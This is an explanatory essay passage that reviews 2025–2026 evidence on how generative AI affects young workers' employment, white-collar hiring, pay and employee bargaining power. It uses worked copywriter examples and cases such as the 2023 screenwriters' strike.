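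Earlier slumps cast doubt on the idea that AI caused the recent fall in young workers' employment. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares people aged 22 to 24 with people aged 35 to 44, using official US employment records. In industries exposed to AI, the younger group's employment recently fell by about 16% relative to the older group's. In the same industries, it fell by about 15% in the 2001 recession and its aftermath and by 18% after 2008, before generative AI existed. Employers evidently cut back on beginners in these jobs whenever they become cautious. But in the earlier slumps older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, whereas this time their employment held up, which fits a technology that mainly replaces beginners' work. The recent result is also fragile, because in a separate household survey the relative fall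 was 12% by one method and 2% by another.

Evidence on whether firms that adopt AI hire fewer junior workers is mixed. Meng and Chen cite Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), who found that US adopters hired juniors more slowly, but they also cite research in which firms that adopted GitHub's Copilot coding assistant hired more entry-level software engineers. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI adoption wasn't the main cause of falling early-career employment, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). Adopters may also differ from other firms in ways that affect hiring. For example, a company that expects a bad year might respond by both buying AI and stopping recruitment.

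The relative decline in young people's employment in US jobs exposed to AI is fairly well established, but AI could have caused anything from a small part of it to most of it.

### The missing white-collar jobs

The slowdown may extend beyond beginners. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would imply. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts the current total at about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while other employment has grown by 4.4 million. The researchers think the gap comes from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs.

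Any estimate of missing jobs depends on the growth path it assumes. If white-collar employment had grown half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, the path would now be about 1.15 million jobs lower and the gap would shrink by three-quarters. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the same institute's chief economist, used a different group of industries and reached a figure twice as large.

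AI isn't the only possible cause of the decline in office jobs. Higher interest rates make expansion more expensive, and many companies hired far more people during the pandemic than they turned out to need. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in the main office-based industries had fallen by 1.9% since November 2022 while their output kept growing. One would expect this if AI let each employee do more, but also if firms had spare staff in 2022 and grew without replacing those who left.

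Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI heavily, entry-level jobs' share of advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while across the whole economy it barely changed. High interest rates alone wouldn't obviously cause that difference. But hiring picked up in October 2026. Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026) puts professional and business services at about 70,000 of the 165,000 jobs the economy added that month, and Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, found that vacancies also jumped in finance and professional services. One good month proves little, but AI kept improving throughout 2026, so a recovery would be hard to explain if AI were the main thing holding hiring back.

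Economy-wide figures can miss changes of this size. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. But people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the ADP sample, so they could lose a fifth of their jobs in some occupations without changing the overall mix much.

### How much of the gain reaches pay

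If employers shared AI's gains with staff, people who use it should earn more. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI's effects on earnings and hours were very close to zero. They linked official records to surveys from 2023 and 2024 of about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, as *AI and jobs* describes. Workplaces did reorganise tasks and create new jobs related to AI.

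A measured effect of zero could have several explanations. An employee who finishes a report an hour early may have nothing else to do that the employer can sell. Salaries adjust slowly, and the surveys predate the best AI agents. A chatbot that everyone in an occupation can use doesn't make any of them harder to replace. Comparing users with non-users would also miss a change that affected both. In the copywriting example, if AI makes up for inexperience, the going rate falls even for copywriters who don't use it.

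*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that earnings in the United States rose in occupations more exposed to AI, with little effect on unemployment. But average earnings can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose an employer has six experienced workers earning $100,000 each and four beginners earning $50,000 each, an average of $80,000. If two beginners leave and the employer doesn't replace them, the average rises to $87,500.

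Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoided this problem by following people who stayed at the same firm and studying new recruits separately. Real base pay for those who stayed grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, and young recruits' starting pay showed no clear relation to exposure. The pay differences were small compared with the gap in employment. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so some senior employees may have gained more than the records show. On the available evidence, AI has changed who gets hired much more than it has changed pay.

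### What strengthens an employee's position

Employees with scarce expertise have the clearest advantage. *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that advertisements for beginner software developers fell by 27% in four years while pay for senior developers rose sharply. Revelio Labs' *AI drives a wedge between junior and senior hiring* (2025) finds that jobs with 10 percentage points more exposure to AI had 11% less demand at entry level and 7% more above it. Both findings are consistent with AI being most useful to experienced workers. AI can therefore raise one person's pay while making it harder for another to get a job in the same occupation.

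Workers of any skill level also have more bargaining power when other jobs are plentiful. Low-paid workers got large raises after the pandemic, and *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) notes that the raises were concentrated among people who changed jobs. Employers have to take a threat to leave seriously when their rivals are short of staff. Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on the economy, therefore argues that governments should put full employment ahead of cash payments to displaced workers. He would use revenue from AI's gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

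AI may also let employees leave and work for themselves. In a Hoover Institution interview, Palagashvili gives the example of a consultant who used to need colleagues to make slides, edit text and do research, and can now get much of that from AI. Her 2026 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Rise of Independent Work*, tests whether more people are doing this. It uses a government survey to sort industries by how much they use AI, then counts applications to start businesses that are unlikely to hire anyone. Applications in the industries that use AI most and in a comparison group had moved roughly in parallel since 2015. Between early 2024 and early 2026, they rose by 26.8% in the first group and stayed flat in the second.

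How much this option is worth to the copywriter depends on how hard they are to replace. If AI is most useful to experienced workers and the copywriter could make $120,000 alone instead of $100,000 at another firm, the employer has to raise the salary from $120,000 to about $130,000. If AI makes up for inexperience, the employer won't pay more than $54,000. A copywriter who could make $65,000 alone should leave, and the employer would lose little.

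Palagashvili says she can't establish that AI was the main cause. Her interviewer, the economist Steven Davis, points out that remote work had already made freelancing more common in many of the same industries. She also accepts that some companies may be turning employees into contractors. A business application could come from a consultant with better prospects working alone or from someone whose employer no longer wanted staff, so a rise in applications isn't clear evidence that workers have gained bargaining power. Very few people who left exposed startups became founders, and the median solo founder in Stripe's figures earned less in 2025 than in 2024.

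Shares can give employees part of the gain even when salaries don't rise. If a startup sets aside 10% of its stock for staff and is later worth $50 million, 20 employees get an average of $250,000 each. AI-native startups have about a quarter fewer employees than others, and with 15 employees the average would be $333,000. Founders and investors might respond by setting aside less, and most startup shares end up worth little. But employees of a very small company may also get bonuses for staying after it is sold, because the buyer often needs the staff as much as the code. At Base44, these bonuses came to about $3 million per employee.

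### What weakens it

Employees are hard to replace partly because they know things nobody else does, such as which supplier is always late. AI can turn much of this knowledge into company data, using the emails, calls and documents that people produce at work. Call-centre staff whose conversations were used to train an AI assistant helped their colleagues do better work but made themselves easier to replace. Salaries agreed before such systems existed probably didn't include payment for this.

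Suppose the copywriter's old drafts and clients' comments let a beginner with AI produce $236,000 instead of $160,000. Those records are then worth up to $76,000 a year to the employer for each beginner who uses them. The copywriter could have asked for some of that before handing the records over, but has little to bargain with once the AI system has them. In most jobs the employer owns the records anyway. Knowledge that is never written down is safer, which may be one reason experienced people have kept their jobs in occupations that depend on practice.

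Young workers face a different problem, because beginners' routine work used to pay for their training. Suppose a firm pays a trainee $60,000 a year and gets $50,000 worth of routine work in return, so training costs it $10,000. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, employing the trainee costs $55,000 a year more than using AI. The firm might still pay, because it will need experienced people later, but a rival can hire the trainee as soon as the training ends, so each firm would rather recruit people whom others have trained.

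In testimony to a US Senate committee, Heck described a similar risk for people without much money or education. Secretarial, bookkeeping and customer-service jobs have long helped people move from low-paid work to something better. Five of the ten largest occupations with high exposure to AI are gateway jobs like these. Heck warned that AI could reduce the number of these jobs and how much people learn in those that remain.

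A shortage of training would take years to affect pay. By the 2030s it would probably help workers who are already experienced, unless AI could also do their work by then.

### Acting together

Employees can have more bargaining power together than alone, because an employer that can easily replace one of them may struggle to replace them all at once. Suppose an employer has 20 copywriters and AI makes up for inexperience. One copywriter who asks for a raise can get at most $4,000 above the going rate. If all 20 stop work and the employer needs three months to replace them, it loses $1.2 million of output and saves $260,000 in pay. Its net loss is $940,000, or $47,000 per copywriter, so it would pay a good deal to avoid the stoppage.

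Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for almost five months in 2023, and their union won an agreement that studios can't require writers to use AI and can't use AI-written text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. The writers didn't try to ban AI, and they may still use it if the company agrees. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts won a contract in 2025 that restricts automation in ports and ties new machinery to new jobs. Both agreements address who benefits when a machine takes over a task, which an individual employee can rarely negotiate.

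Most office workers in the United States have no union, but they can still organise. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The dispute was about how their work was used, not pay. Google was also competing hard for AI engineers at the time, and a petition from workers it could easily replace would have had less influence.

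AI can also weaken a strike. If the employer's AI system could produce half the usual copy without any copywriters, a three-month strike would cost the employer $600,000 of output but save it $260,000 in pay. Its loss would drop to $340,000, or $17,000 per copywriter.
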